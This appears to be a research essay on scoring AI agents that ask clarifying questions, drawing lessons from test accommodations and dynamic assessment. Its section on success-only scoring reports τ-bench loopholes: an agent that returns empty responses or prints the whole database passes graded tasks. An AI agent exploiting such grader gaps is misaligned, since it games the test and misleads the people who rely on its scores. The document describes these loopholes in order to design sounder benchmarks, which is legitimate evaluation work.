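Experts disagree about whether speed is part of the skill that the SAT, the American college admission test, is meant to measure. In Education Next's *Support Builds For Making the SAT Untimed For Everyone*, the measurement professor Gregory Cizek argues that the test has to be timed because it predicts success at college, where students also work to deadlines. Colker, who favours an untimed or extended SAT, wants test developers to prove that strict limits are necessary before imposing them. Test scores alone can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the scores should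 predict. Evaluators face the same problem when they disagree about whether an agent should have to work without a user to consult.

### Why a larger gain does not prove validity

Buzick and Stone (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation*, pooled 19 studies and found that reading a test aloud raised the scores of pupils with disabilities by an average of 0.56 standard deviations in reading but only 0.13 in mathematics. Pupils without disabilities also gained on reading tests, but less. This differential boost occurred on reading tests, where reading aloud is most likely to replace the skill being tested. A large gain among the pupils an accommodation is meant to help can therefore mean either that it removed an obstacle or that it replaced the skill.

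The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) illustrates the point with an imaginary spelling test. A class takes the test once under ordinary conditions and again with permission to request a dictionary. Suppose pupils who are still learning English improve and native speakers don't. This result fits the interaction hypothesis perfectly, yet the second test no longer measures spelling. The native speakers may have failed to improve only because they were reluctant to request a dictionary or were already close to full marks.

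The dictionary is also more like a question channel than extra time or large print is, because the pupil has to ask for it. If an agent scores the same on complete tasks with and without a question channel, it may have had no use for answers or may never have asked for any. To tell which, an evaluator needs to count the questions and ideally read the replies.

The National Research Council recommends checking scores against an independent measure of the skill. College grades can serve as that measure for the SAT. In the 1980s, researchers examined students with learning disabilities who could spend up to 12 hours on the SAT, which normally took about three. Their college grades were lower than their SAT scores predicted, and the gap grew with the amount of extra time. Their high school grades predicted their college grades well, which suggests that the very long sessions had inflated their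 SAT scores.

To get the matching evidence for agents, an evaluator would score them with and without a question channel, then check which scores better predicted how well the same agents did real work for users who could answer their questions. The experiments on asking described so far don't allow that comparison because they used benchmark tasks and mostly simulated users.

### The same design for agents

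For agents, the two factors are whether the task is complete or underspecified and whether a question channel is available. Each agent attempts tasks in all four combinations. To find the interaction, subtract the channel's effect on complete tasks from its effect on underspecified ones:

(underspecified with channel − underspecified without) − (complete with channel − complete without)

Suppose an agent passes 30% of underspecified tasks without a channel for asking questions and 60% with one, and 80% of complete tasks either way. The interaction, meaning the difference between the two gains, is 30 percentage points. If the channel also raised the pass rate on complete tasks to 90%, the interaction would shrink to 20 points, and a third of the gain on underspecified tasks might come from help that isn't specific to missing information.

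The possible results call for different readings, at least for a score that is meant to show technical skill:

| Effect of the channel on underspecified tasks | Effect on complete tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | No change | Answers restore the missing facts, so the channel works as an accommodation |
| Larger rise | Smaller rise | Some "complete" tasks have gaps, or the answers also help with the work |
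| Rise | Equal rise | The channel gives general help and works as a modification |
| No change | No change | The agent doesn't ask, asks about the wrong things or can't use the answers |
| Rise | Fall | The agent also asks when it has no need to, and its work suffers |

When both scores rise, reading the transcripts should show why. The agent may have asked where to save a file that the grader checks for in a specific location, which means the supposedly complete task left out a requirement. Or the agent may have asked how to fix the bug and the simulated user told it, which is a fault in the channel.

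The result is harder to interpret when neither score changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from being able to ask questions on the coding tasks set by Pu and colleagues, probably because it seldom asked. To find out whether an agent could use the answers if it had them, an evaluator can require it to ask questions, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did, or put the missing facts directly in the prompt.

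A small score gap between complete and underspecified tasks isn't necessarily good news either. Sireci and colleagues describe a study by Abedi and colleagues in which simplifying the English of a test narrowed the gap between native speakers and pupils learning the language because the native speakers scored worse. Letting agents ask questions could likewise narrow the gap by distracting them from work they would otherwise have finished on the complete tasks.

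The effect of help is much easier to isolate with agents than with schoolchildren. Pupils who receive accommodations differ from other pupils in their courses, schools and teachers, but an evaluator can run one agent on the same task with and without the ability to ask questions, and start each run with no memory of the others. The evaluator also decides which facts are missing, and so knows far better than a teacher when help is needed.

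But the interaction is noisy because it combines the sampling errors of four pass rates. With 100 separate tasks in each combination and pass rates near 50%, each pass rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the interaction has one of 10. Using matched versions of the same tasks can reduce the interaction's standard error. The classroom research has the same problem. Meloy and colleagues found no significant interaction, but their sample included only 68 pupils with a reading disability, so the result is weak evidence that the two groups gained the same amount.

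Scores near the top or bottom of the scale also hide effects. Zuriff criticised an extra-time experiment in which students who finished within the normal time had no way to improve their scores afterwards. An agent that already passes every complete task can't show any benefit from being able to ask questions on those tasks.

### The combination that benchmarks leave out

Huang and colleagues compared their benchmark with eight related ones. Six of the eight contain underspecified tasks, but only two, UnderSpecBench and the benchmark by Pu and colleagues, explicitly group those tasks with fuller versions in the main evaluation. Of these two, only the benchmark by Pu and colleagues lets agents ask questions and get answers.

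Some of the benchmarks missing from that comparison come close to the full design. The table shows what several teams measured in each combination.

| Work | Complete, no channel | Complete, with channel | Underspecified, no channel | Underspecified, with channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Success | – | Success | Estimate |
| Pu and colleagues | Success | – | Success | Success |
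| Trinh and colleagues | Success | – | Success | Success |
| Chen and colleagues | Success, one model | – | Success, one model whose user refused to answer | Success |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Success | How often agents asked | Success | Success and how often agents asked |

None of these teams reports success rates for complete tasks with a question channel. The omission is clearest in the results from Pu and colleagues, who matched each underspecified tool-use task to one complete original. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the underspecified tasks without a question channel and 78% with one, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. It solved 100% of the originals, so the channel recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points that the agent had lost.

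This agent already had a perfect score on the original tasks, so a channel for asking questions could not raise it. Testing the missing combination, complete tasks with a channel, could only reveal harm, such as needless questions that derail the work. This test could matter more for other agents. GPT-5.2 did much better on coding tasks when it could ask questions, but without results for the missing combination, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from recovering missing facts and how much from having someone to consult.

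The estimate by Huang and colleagues uses an assumed result for one of the four combinations. It treats an underspecified task with a helpful user as equivalent to a complete task with no user, an equivalence that the four-way design would test.

Research on the decision to ask comes closer to testing agents on complete tasks while allowing them to ask questions. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to ask questions and uses IN3, a collection of vague and fully specified instructions. The trained agent asked questions on 85.6% of the vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. An agent that always asked would score perfectly on the vague instructions and fail on every complete one, so only the second figure detects unnecessary questions. Among the methods compared, some that asked about equally often differed considerably in how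 often they were right. However, a correct decision to ask does not mean the agent will finish the task.

Ning and colleagues apply a similar idea to single details. Each of their phone tasks has something missing, and they label which missing details the agent could have looked up. This makes it possible to count needless questions without a separate set of complete tasks. They point out that an earlier benchmark, MobileWorld, lets agents ask but gives them no history, so agents must ask about every missing detail. Two others, VitaBench 2.0 and KnowU-Bench, include histories but don't label which details the agent could find there. The labels don't show whether being able to ask changes how well an agent does when nothing is missing.

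Deducting points for irrelevant questions also fails to test whether an agent can recognise a task that needs no clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), in its overview of clarification benchmarks, notes that HiL-Bench penalises over-asking as well as failures to ask. But every task in HiL-Bench has planted gaps, so an agent that always assumed it had something to ask about would be right every time.

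The missing combination should take little extra work to test where the complete original tasks already exist. The evaluator reruns them with the same question tool switched on and a simulated user who can reply that the instructions already cover the point.

### Should a score carry a note about its conditions?

An evaluator who can't show that two conditions give comparable scores can label each score with its condition. American admission testing programs did this for years and stopped after a lawsuit.

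Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, took the GMAT, a business school admission test, with extra time and a special computer. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) flagged his score with a note that he had taken the test under changed conditions. According to Education Week's *Special Education* (2002), he sued ETS in July 1999 after the business schools he applied to rejected him. The settlement papers published by Disability Rights Advocates (2012), the organisation that represented him, record the claim that flagging extra time violated the Americans with Disabilities Act and other laws.

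ETS settled in December 2000 and agreed to stop flagging the GMAT and several other tests, according to Disability Rights Advocates' *Breimhorst v. ETS*. Education Next's *Disabling the SAT* criticizes ETS for giving in instead of facing a trial. The SAT belonged to the College Board, which agreed with the plaintiffs to refer the question to a panel of experts. After the panel reported, the College Board agreed in July 2002 to stop flagging extra time. The change took effect on 1 October 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Breimhorst v. Educational Testing Service*.

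Four of the panel's six voting members signed the majority report, *The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities* (Gregg, Mather and colleagues, 2002). Much of their case concerned comparability. Students with disabilities who first took the SAT in standard time and then retook it with extra time gained an average of 45 points on the verbal section and 38 in mathematics. Students without disabilities who took it twice in standard time gained 13 and 12. The majority concluded that the extended-time scores were closer to what the students could do. But the same figures would also be expected if extra time gave an unfair advantage, so they can't settle the question. The comparison also lacks a group of students without disabilities who retook the test with extra time.

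The majority's evidence on prediction was stronger. Extended-time scores overpredicted the college grades of men with learning disabilities by 0.21 on a standardised scale, but those of women with learning disabilities by only 0.02. Ordinary scores overpredicted the grades of African-American men by 0.22, and nobody proposed flagging those scores. Gregg and colleagues concluded that the College Board was flagging a group of people instead of a testing condition.

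Under the 1999 edition of the Standards, the professional rule at the time, a score should carry no flag when there was credible evidence of comparability. Otherwise, test users should get specific information about the change if the law allowed it. Gregg and colleagues described the evidence as mixed, with no formal reliability studies of the current SAT, so on measurement grounds alone the rule called for some kind of note.

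Critics said much the same. Carolina Journal's *SAT Changes Fuel Policy Debate* reports that the panel's two measurement experts answered "not sure" and "no" when asked whether scores with and without extra time were comparable. One of them, Stephen Sireci, still signed the majority report.

The social argument probably influenced the decision more. A flag showed every admissions office that the applicant had a disability. Gregg and colleagues argued that this discouraged students from requesting time they needed, and they cited findings that colleges admitted too few applicants with flagged scores.

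Removing the flag had its own risks. Mandinach, Laitusis and Camara (2002), in *The Impact of Flagging on the Admission Process*, found that all three groups they surveyed worried that students without disabilities would obtain diagnoses to get extra time. A critic in the Los Angeles Times' *Extra Time Given for SAT Testing Will No Longer Be Noted* (2002) expected more families to pay for a diagnosis once the flag no longer deterred them. Access was already uneven. Education Next's *Unflagged SATs* cites Californian figures for 2000 showing that white students made up 84% of those tested under special conditions and 68% of those tested under standard ones. None of the 1,439 students who took the test at ten inner-city Los Angeles schools received an accommodation.

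The case for labelling is much stronger for agents, because a note that an agent could ask questions discloses a fact about the test without exposing anyone's medical history. The worry about gaming still applies. If a leaderboard doesn't show which agents had a question channel, every submitter has a reason to add one and no reason to mention it.

The SAT dispute also suggests how to word the label. A mark that appears only beside unusual results looks like a warning, and submitters might stop their agents from asking questions to avoid it. A leaderboard could instead state the conditions for every entry: whether the tasks were complete, whether the agent could ask, who or what answered, and whether the prompt discouraged questions. Without that information, readers could mistake Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 47%, 78% and 100% for those of three different agents.

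### Where the comparison with disability breaks down

Schools and examination boards owe accommodations to people with disabilities. Lovett explains that American law requires reasonable accommodations, but not changes that fundamentally alter a test. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard handbook, counts test takers' access to what a test measures as part of fairness. A pupil's claim to a large-print exam paper doesn't depend on whether it would make the score more useful to an employer.

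The reason to let agents ask questions is to make the scores more useful to the people who rely on them. Evaluators should give all submitters the same conditions, but they need not allow questions if that would make the results less informative.

A blind pupil needs Braille or a reader for any printed test, whereas an agent needs an answer because a particular task lacks a fact. The evaluator can often add that fact to the task. This is usually the better remedy in a test of technical skill because a question channel, unlike large print, takes effort from the test-taker. The channel helps only an agent that notices the missing fact and asks a good question, so scores on underspecified tasks with a channel always depend partly on skill at asking.

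When a buyer wants to know how an agent will work alongside people, asking clarifying questions is part of what the test should measure, and a test that gives the agent no way to ask leaves it out. But Lovett warns that accommodated scores may not generalise to settings where the accommodation is unavailable. An agent that scores well with a simulated user who replies immediately may do much worse on an overnight job, when the person who knows the answer is asleep.

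## How should help be counted? Lessons from dynamic assessment

In dynamic assessment, the examiner deliberately helps the learner during the test, and the learner's response to that help becomes part of the result. Test accommodations, by contrast, are meant to leave the meaning of a score unchanged. Psychologists have used dynamic assessment since the 1960s, mostly with children whose ordinary scores seemed to underestimate their ability. They have had to work out how to record help, whether to give everyone the same help, and what a score earned with help predicts. An evaluator who lets an agent ask clarifying questions has to work out the same things.

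### Two children with the same score

The idea comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In a lecture from the 1930s, published in English as *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development* (2011), he described two ten-year-olds who could each solve problems alone up to the level of a typical eight-year-old. He then helped them with harder problems, for example by asking leading questions or starting a solution and letting the child finish it. With this help, one child could solve problems for twelve-year-olds, and the other only those for nine-year-olds.

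Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can solve alone and what they can solve with guidance the zone of proximal development. In his example, the zone was four years for one child and one year for the other. He argued that independent work shows which abilities have matured, while the zone shows which are still maturing and what the child will soon be able to do alone.

Vygotsky also reported that the zone predicted children's progress at school better than IQ did. Pupils with similar zones and different IQs developed more alike than pupils with similar IQs and different zones. He said that this research covered large numbers of children, but his lecture gives no figures, so others needed to test the claim.

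### Scripted help or free interaction?

Budoff, an American psychologist, developed one of the first such tests outside the Soviet Union. According to *Prevailing Models of Dynamic Assessment* (Poehner, 2008), he suspected that intelligence tests misjudged many poor children because the children had never seen such problems before. He gave children an established test, taught them strategies for solving its problems and then tested them again. He classed them as high scorers if they did well from the start, gainers if they improved after the teaching, and nongainers if they did badly both times.

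Researchers call this format the sandwich, because the teaching comes between two tests. In the other format, the cake, the examiner helps whenever the learner gets stuck on an item. The sandwich produces a score before any help is given, but it doesn't show which part of the teaching made the difference. In the cake format, the examiner can see which hint each learner needed for each problem.

Budoff taught everyone in the same way. Reuven Feuerstein, who worked in Israel with immigrant children and children with learning difficulties, had the examiner constantly adapt the help to the child. The examiner gives as much help as possible, in as many forms as possible. The aim is to change the child's thinking and so find out how far it can change.

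Budoff objected that in an unscripted session nobody can separate the examiner's contribution from the child's, so two children's results may differ only because their examiners did. According to *Fine-Grained Assessment of Children's Text Comprehension Skills*, scripted help takes less time and gives results that are easier to compare across students, while free interaction aims for the best performance each student can reach.

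Scripts also have a drawback when students run into unexpected problems. Poehner imagines a language teacher who has prepared a set of hints and then finds two students struggling with something she didn't foresee. If she keeps to the script, she withholds help that would have worked and the students look less capable than they are, but departing from it means she can no longer compare them fairly with the rest of the class.

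The better choice depends on how the examiner plans to use the result. In *Dynamic assessment*, Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018) distinguish dynamic testing, which uses help to measure people better, from dynamic assessment in a narrower sense, which uses the test to plan how to teach them. A benchmark that ranks agents is much closer to dynamic testing, so comparability matters more than finding the best help for each agent.

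### Counting hints

Some researchers make help comparable by ordering it from least to most explicit. In a language aptitude test by Guthke and colleagues in Leipzig, which Poehner describes, the learner sees rows of shapes labelled with words from an invented language and has to supply the words for the last row. After a wrong answer, the examiner first asks the learner to think again. The second hint is to consider which rows are most relevant, and the third names rows three and four. The fourth adds a suggestion to look at differences in the positions of the shapes and words. If the learner still gets it wrong, the examiner gives and explains the answer, "gadu ski la".

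The same five steps apply to every item. Learners receive a score based on how many hints and how much time they needed, along with a profile of their errors and the kinds of help that worked. In one version, the examiner also asks for the rule behind each correct answer, which exposes lucky guesses.

Campione, Brown and colleagues (1984), in *The zone of proximal development*, went further by studying what learners could do with what they had just learned. Their graduated prompts work as follows:

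1. The learner tries a problem alone.
2. If the learner is stuck, the examiner gives the vaguest hint, then more explicit ones until the learner solves the problem. The last hint is the solution.
3. The learner continues with similar problems until able to solve them unaided. The number of hints needed to get there measures the speed of learning.
4. The examiner then sets problems that combine the same principles in new ways, followed by problems that need an additional rule, and finally more complex ones. Hints remain available throughout.

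The result covers both how quickly the learner picked up the principles and how far the learner could extend them. *Rethinking transfer* supports this kind of testing. It argues that applying old knowledge to a new problem usually involves learning something more, and that a test without help or feedback can't detect that learning.

Poehner objects that counting hints reduces development to how fast a learner reaches a fixed end point, whereas Vygotsky cared about where the learner could go next. The objection is reasonable for teaching, but less so for a benchmark, which has a fixed end point anyway.

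Counting hints makes sense because hints make up for ability the learner lacks. The help needed ranges from "think again," for a learner who understood nearly everything, to the full explanation, for one who understood little. So the ideal number of hints is zero, and each hint is evidence of something the learner couldn't do.

### One test, three scores

A computer can give the hints and count them. Poehner and Lantolf built online reading and listening tests for second-language learners, which they describe in *Bringing the ZPD into the equation* (2013). When a learner chooses a wrong answer, the program offers a hint, and the hints become more explicit with each further mistake.

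The program produces three scores. The independent score, which Poehner and Lantolf call the actual score, counts only first responses. The mediated score adds partial credit for answers reached with hints. The learning potential score is based on the gain from the independent score to the mediated score. In *Computerized dynamic assessment (C-DA)*, Poehner, Zhang and Lu (2015) also break results down by the language feature each question tests, so a teacher can see where the learner needed support.

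The formula for the third score comes from Kozulin and Garb, who worked with adults learning to read English:

learning potential score = (2 × post-test − pre-test) / maximum score

This equals the gain plus the post-test score, each divided by the maximum score. A computerised test uses the independent score in place of the pre-test score and the mediated score in place of the post-test score.

Suppose a test has ten questions worth four points each, and every hint costs one point. Four invented learners might get these results:

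| Learner | Independent score | Mediated score | Learning potential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 35 | 1.25 |
| Ben | 20 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Carla | 32 | 35 | 0.95 |
| Dev | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |

Ana and Ben each answered five questions correctly at the first attempt, so an ordinary test would give them the same score. On each of the other questions, Ana needed one hint and Ben needed three. The formula gives them different scores, in keeping with Vygotsky's view that assessment should consider what learners can do with help.

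It also separates Ana and Carla, who have the same mediated score. Ana comes out far ahead because she started lower, and she even beats Dev, who made no mistakes. The formula does this by design, since each point on the pre-test lowers the result. The ranking makes sense for finding pupils who would benefit from more teaching, because Dev has nothing left to learn from this material, but it is wrong as a ranking of how well people can do the work.

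### Does the response to help predict anything?

In 1998 Grigorenko and Sternberg reviewed the main approaches to dynamic testing and judged them promising but not yet convincingly proven. Ten years later, Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies of how well dynamic tests predict later achievement. Dynamic and ordinary tests predicted it about equally well, but when researchers used both, the dynamic tests explained some differences in reading, writing and mathematics that the ordinary tests had missed.

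Caffrey and colleagues also found that tests predicted better when the examiner gave everyone the same help than when the help depended on the learner's responses. This supports Budoff's side, at least where prediction is the purpose. However, the studies also differed in their pupils and the outcomes they predicted, so the format of the help may not explain the whole difference.

How much dynamic tests add varies greatly with the skill. In a systematic review of reading studies, Dixon and colleagues found that dynamic tests typically explained a further 1% to 9% of the variation in reading fluency. For reading comprehension, dynamic tests of how well children understood the parts of words explained a further 4% to 33.4%, while a dynamic test of decoding added only 1%. None of the studies examined whether the tests were valid for children from different cultural and language backgrounds,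 although fairness to these children is one of the main arguments for dynamic testing.

Tutoring software is a closer parallel to agent benchmarks because it records every attempt. ASSISTments, an online system for school mathematics, gives pupils hints or breaks a problem into smaller steps when they get stuck. It marks a problem as correct only if the pupil solved it without help, so it can teach pupils and still measure what they can do alone.

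Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger (2009), in *Addressing The Assessment Challenge In An Online System*, used these records to predict pupils' results in the Massachusetts state examination. Their predictions were better when they included measures of how much help pupils had needed, such as the numbers of hints and attempts, than when they used only right and wrong answers. This is plausible because, of two pupils who got the same problem wrong, one may have needed one more hint to solve it and the other five. Learning during a test may make pupils' knowledge harder to measure, which Feng and colleagues (2010), in *Student modeling in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, compare to trying to hit a moving target. In the 2009 study, the record of help more than made up for this difficulty.

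How well a test predicts later performance also depends on what happens after the test. Elliott and colleagues imagine a struggling pupil in whom a dynamic assessment reveals a lot of untapped potential. If her school keeps teaching her as before, she will probably continue to struggle, and the prediction will fail. They conclude that the predictive value of such a test depends partly on the environment. Similarly, a score that an agent earned with a responsive user may not predict how it will perform with a less responsive one.

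There is less evidence that the tests improve teaching. Elliott and colleagues find that support for their educational use still comes mainly from case studies. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* reports some evidence that the tests have predictive value, but less that they have beneficial consequences. It adds that research on dynamic testing has become less common, partly because feedback and teaching are hard to standardise.

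### The trouble with gain scores

Any score based on improvement is affected by measurement error in both tests. A child who was unlucky on the first test will probably do better on the second even if the teaching had no effect, and Budoff's method might classify that child as a gainer.

Psychologists measure this problem with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If the two tests have equally spread scores and independent errors, the reliability of the gain is:

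(average reliability of the two tests − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose both tests have a good reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.80. The gain then has a reliability of only 0.50, so half of the variation in gains is noise. Under the same assumptions, the learning potential score has a reliability of 0.72. It gives the post-test double weight, so it behaves partly like an ordinary post-test score.

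Defenders of gain scores reply that low reliability isn't inevitable. A high correlation between the tests means that most people improved by similar amounts, so there were few real differences in improvement to measure. If some learners respond strongly to help and others hardly at all, the correlation falls. At a correlation of 0.50, the reliability of the gain rises to 0.80.

An examiner can also avoid subtraction by reporting the independent score next to the number of hints and letting readers compare them. Another option is to model the effect of hints statistically. *IRT-Based Adaptive Hints to Scaffold Learning in Programming* combines graded hints with item response theory, a family of models that estimate a person's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of answers. Such a model can treat a problem with a hint as an easier version of the same problem.

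Evaluators of agents have a simpler remedy because they can clear an agent's memory and have it repeat a task many times, with and without help. A child remembers the first test, so they may score higher on a second one even without help. Repeated runs reduce the chance variation that makes individual gains hard to trust, but they can't correct for a poor choice of tasks.

### Why do people ask for help?

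In the procedures described so far, the examiner decides when to help. If the learner has to ask instead, the number of hints also depends on whether the learner is willing to ask and knows when to.

Older research often treated asking for help as a sign of dependence. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, argued that this view ignored what learners lose by not asking, and distinguished two purposes for seeking help. In executive help-seeking, the learner wants someone else to solve the problem. In instrumental help-seeking, the learner wants just enough help to solve the problem alone, such as a hint or an explanation. A learner who is good at instrumental help-seeking gets help when they need it and refuses it otherwise.

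Counting hints doesn't distinguish between these purposes. Aleven and Koedinger studied pupils using a computer geometry tutor and found that many clicked quickly through the hints to reach the last one, which gave away the answer. Others made repeated errors and never opened a hint. Baker and colleagues later found that pupils who often exploited a tutor's hints and feedback in this way learned less than their classmates. In a test with graduated prompts, a pupil who clicks through every hint out of laziness gets the same mark as one who needed them all.

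A small number of requests is also ambiguous. Nelson-Le Gall cites research showing that people ask most when they know a moderate amount. Experts have little to ask, and beginners don't know enough to recognise what they are missing. In one experiment with a difficult construction task, three-year-olds needed the adult tutor most but ignored the tutor most often. Four- and five-year-olds asked for help when they ran into difficulty or wanted to check a solution.

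Counts of agents' questions are ambiguous in the same way. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest question recall of the seven agents in Ning and colleagues' phone tasks, but someone who saw only how few messages it sent might think it was very independent.

People's willingness to seek help also depends on how they expect others to judge them. Nelson-Le Gall describes work by Ames, who argued that students seek help less when they want to appear competent than when they want to learn. Some children keep working alone long after they have stopped making progress, to put off being judged a failure. A developer who selects or trains agents on a test that deducts marks for requesting help may produce similar behaviour, even if the agents have no such motive.

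### A hint is not a clarifying answer

When an agent asks "Which team?" and the user replies "finance", the reply gives the agent a fact that only the user had, without improving the agent's ability. A more capable learner would have solved Guthke's word puzzle without hints, but a more capable agent still wouldn't know which of two teams the user had in mind.

Some requests during agent tests do resemble requests for hints, so an evaluator has to look at what the reply supplies:

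| The agent asks | The reply supplies | Could a more capable agent do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I stop this function from timing out?" | Technical ability | Yes |
| "Which restaurant do you usually go to?", when past bookings are in the log | A fact the agent could have looked up | Yes |
| "What time, and for how many people?" | A fact only the user has | No |
| "May I cancel the existing booking?" | Permission | No |

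The request about the function is instrumental if the agent wants an explanation and executive if it wants a finished solution. The question about the restaurant is mildly executive, because it asks the user to do work that the agent could have done. The last two fit neither category, because the agent isn't trying to learn a skill or avoid work, and it can't properly finish the task without a reply.

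Deducting for every request therefore makes sense for hints but not for clarifying answers. If the four-point scale from the language test were applied to a task with four gaps, an agent that asked exactly the four necessary questions and then did everything correctly would score zero, the same as an agent that never started the task.

When a task has only one gap, an agent that asks gets three points, while an agent that guesses gets four if it is right and none if it is wrong. The deduction for asking therefore makes guessing score higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above 75%. That threshold might be acceptable for choosing a chart colour, but it is too low for deciding who receives a confidential report.

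Even a necessary question takes up the user's time, and an evaluator can report that time separately. It measures the burden on the user, whereas a hint count measures what the learner can't do. If one deduction combines the two, a low mark could mean that the agent is incompetent or merely that the user wrote a poor request.

Vygotsky's prediction about later unaided performance also doesn't apply to agents. A child who solves a problem with a hint has begun to learn how to solve such problems alone. An agent that learns that one user's report goes to finance is no better at working out where another user's report should go. If the agent has lasting memory, the stored fact may save it from asking the same user again, but it hasn't gained a general ability. So a high mediated score on underspecified tasks predicts good work when a user is available, but is no reason to expect the agent to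 manage later without one.

### Hints for noticing the gap

There is one ability in asking that hints can measure, which is recognising that something is missing. Current agents are weak at this, and an evaluator could adapt graduated prompts to find out how weak. For the task "Send the report to the team", the steps might be:

1. The agent has a question channel, but the prompt doesn't mention missing information.
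2. The prompt says that requests sometimes leave things out.
3. The prompt tells the agent to check for missing details before it acts.
4. The prompt says that this particular request lacks a detail.
5. The prompt says that the request doesn't identify the team.
6. The prompt says that the team is finance.

The agent starts afresh at each step. For the first five steps, the evaluator records the earliest one at which the agent asks the right question. A correct guess doesn't count. The sixth step tests whether the agent can do the task once it has the missing fact, and if it can't, missing information was not its only problem.

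In this design, the hints replace ability, so needing fewer is better. The answer "finance" carries no penalty, because even a perfect agent would have to ask for it.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues have already tried part of such a ladder with their shortened bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about more of these reports when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, so it evidently had some ability to recognise gaps that it didn't show under the weaker prompt. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so an evaluator would need more explicit steps to learn whether it missed the gaps or noticed them and continued without asking.

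The evaluator should also run complete tasks through the first three steps, but not the fourth and fifth, which would be false there. If an agent asks about nearly every complete task too, as Llama 3.1 70B did under strong encouragement, an early question from it is little evidence that it has recognised a gap.

### What agent tests can borrow

Reporting two scores, as dynamic assessment does, transfers well to agent benchmarks. An independent score measures what an agent achieves when nobody answers its questions, and a mediated score measures what it achieves with a fixed, recorded kind of help. Poehner and Lantolf can get both scores from one sitting because their learners answer before they receive a hint. An agent usually asks before it has an answer to mark, so the evaluator needs separate runs with and without the question channel.

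Combining the two scores into a learning potential score would be a mistake, because a submitter could raise an agent's rank by making it worse at working alone. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the tool-use tasks of Pu and colleagues without a question channel and 78% with one, which would give it a score of 1.09. An agent that solved every task under both conditions would get 1.00 and rank below it. An agent that gave up whenever it couldn't ask, but also solved 78% with a channel, would get 1.56.

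Scripted help also suits agent tests, for Budoff's reason. If a simulated user explains more to one agent than to another, the difference between their scores partly reflects the user. The question tool of Trinh and colleagues is almost purely scripted, since it returns either a registered fact or a fixed refusal. Like Poehner's language teacher, it can't handle a reasonable request that its designers didn't foresee. An evaluator can reduce this problem by reading the refused questions after a trial run and adding the sensible ones to the script before the real test, so that every agent benefits.

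Finally, evaluators can log help in as much detail as tutoring software does. They can record each question, the reply, when in the run the agent asked, and whether the reply made up for a lack of ability, gave a fact the agent could have found, or gave something only the user could provide. Guthke asked for the rule behind a correct answer, and evaluators could similarly record what the agent relied on when it chose finance without asking. Anyone who disagrees with the evaluator's deductions could then use the log to score the same runs under a different rule.

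## How can questions be turned into a score?

To score a log of an agent's questions, an evaluator has to decide how much to reward a useful answer and how much to penalize an interruption. Evaluators have proposed several formulas for this, which can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 complete tasks and 40 underspecified tasks that each lack one fact. Agent A never asks questions. It solves 48 of the complete tasks and, by guessing, 4 of the underspecified ones. Agent B asks one question on each underspecified task and one unnecessary question on each of 15 complete tasks. If a simulated user answers, B solves 48 complete tasks and 32 underspecified ones.

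### Success alone

The simplest formula counts solved tasks and ignores questions. If B gets answers to its questions, it beats A by 80 to 52. If asking a question ends the run, B fails all 40 underspecified tasks and the 15 complete ones on which it asked. It would have solved 12 of those 15, so its score falls to 36 and A wins. B behaves the same way in both cases, so the change in its score comes from the harness.

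When answers are available, this formula rewards questions that lead to more solved tasks but does not penalize needless ones. An agent that asked questions on all 100 tasks could still match B's 80.

Counting successes can even reward an agent for doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, a customer service benchmark by Yao and colleagues. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader counts these tasks as solved if the database stays unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent that asked one question and then gave up would also leave the database unchanged, so it would pass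 the same tasks.

In a few other τ-bench tasks, the grader only searches the agent's messages for certain text from the database, so an agent that printed the whole database would pass. Such an agent would cover every possible meaning of a request without asking which one the user intended.

Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist from such cases, and it includes comparisons with baselines. For a test with questions, useful baselines would be an agent that does nothing, one that never asks and one that asks on every task. If any of them scores well, the formula or the tasks need revision.

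### Gain per question

Pu and colleagues measure an agent's gain per question by subtracting its score without a question channel from its score with one, then dividing the difference by the number of questions. If A's results show how B would do without a channel, B gains 28 tasks from 55 questions, or about 0.51 of a task per question.

The ratio is highest for agents that ask rarely and only when the answer is very likely to help. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ratio, 0.24 percentage points per question. It asked in only 18% of runs, and its success rate rose by 4.8 points. GPT-5.2 gained 6.5 points but asked so much more often that its ratio was 0.04, so ranking by the ratio would put it below Gemini 3 Pro despite its larger improvement.

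An average also doesn't show how much the last few questions helped. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and ran it 300 times with each. They measured gains in partial credit for completed steps.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain (points) | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only if essential | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |
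| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |

The first two rows have the same ratio, although the agent in the second row gained 6.6 points more. It asked 62 more questions, so each added about 0.11 points. The agent in the last row asked another 80 questions but gained only 2.3 more points, or 0.03 per question. An evaluator needs the gain per extra question to judge whether an agent asks too much.

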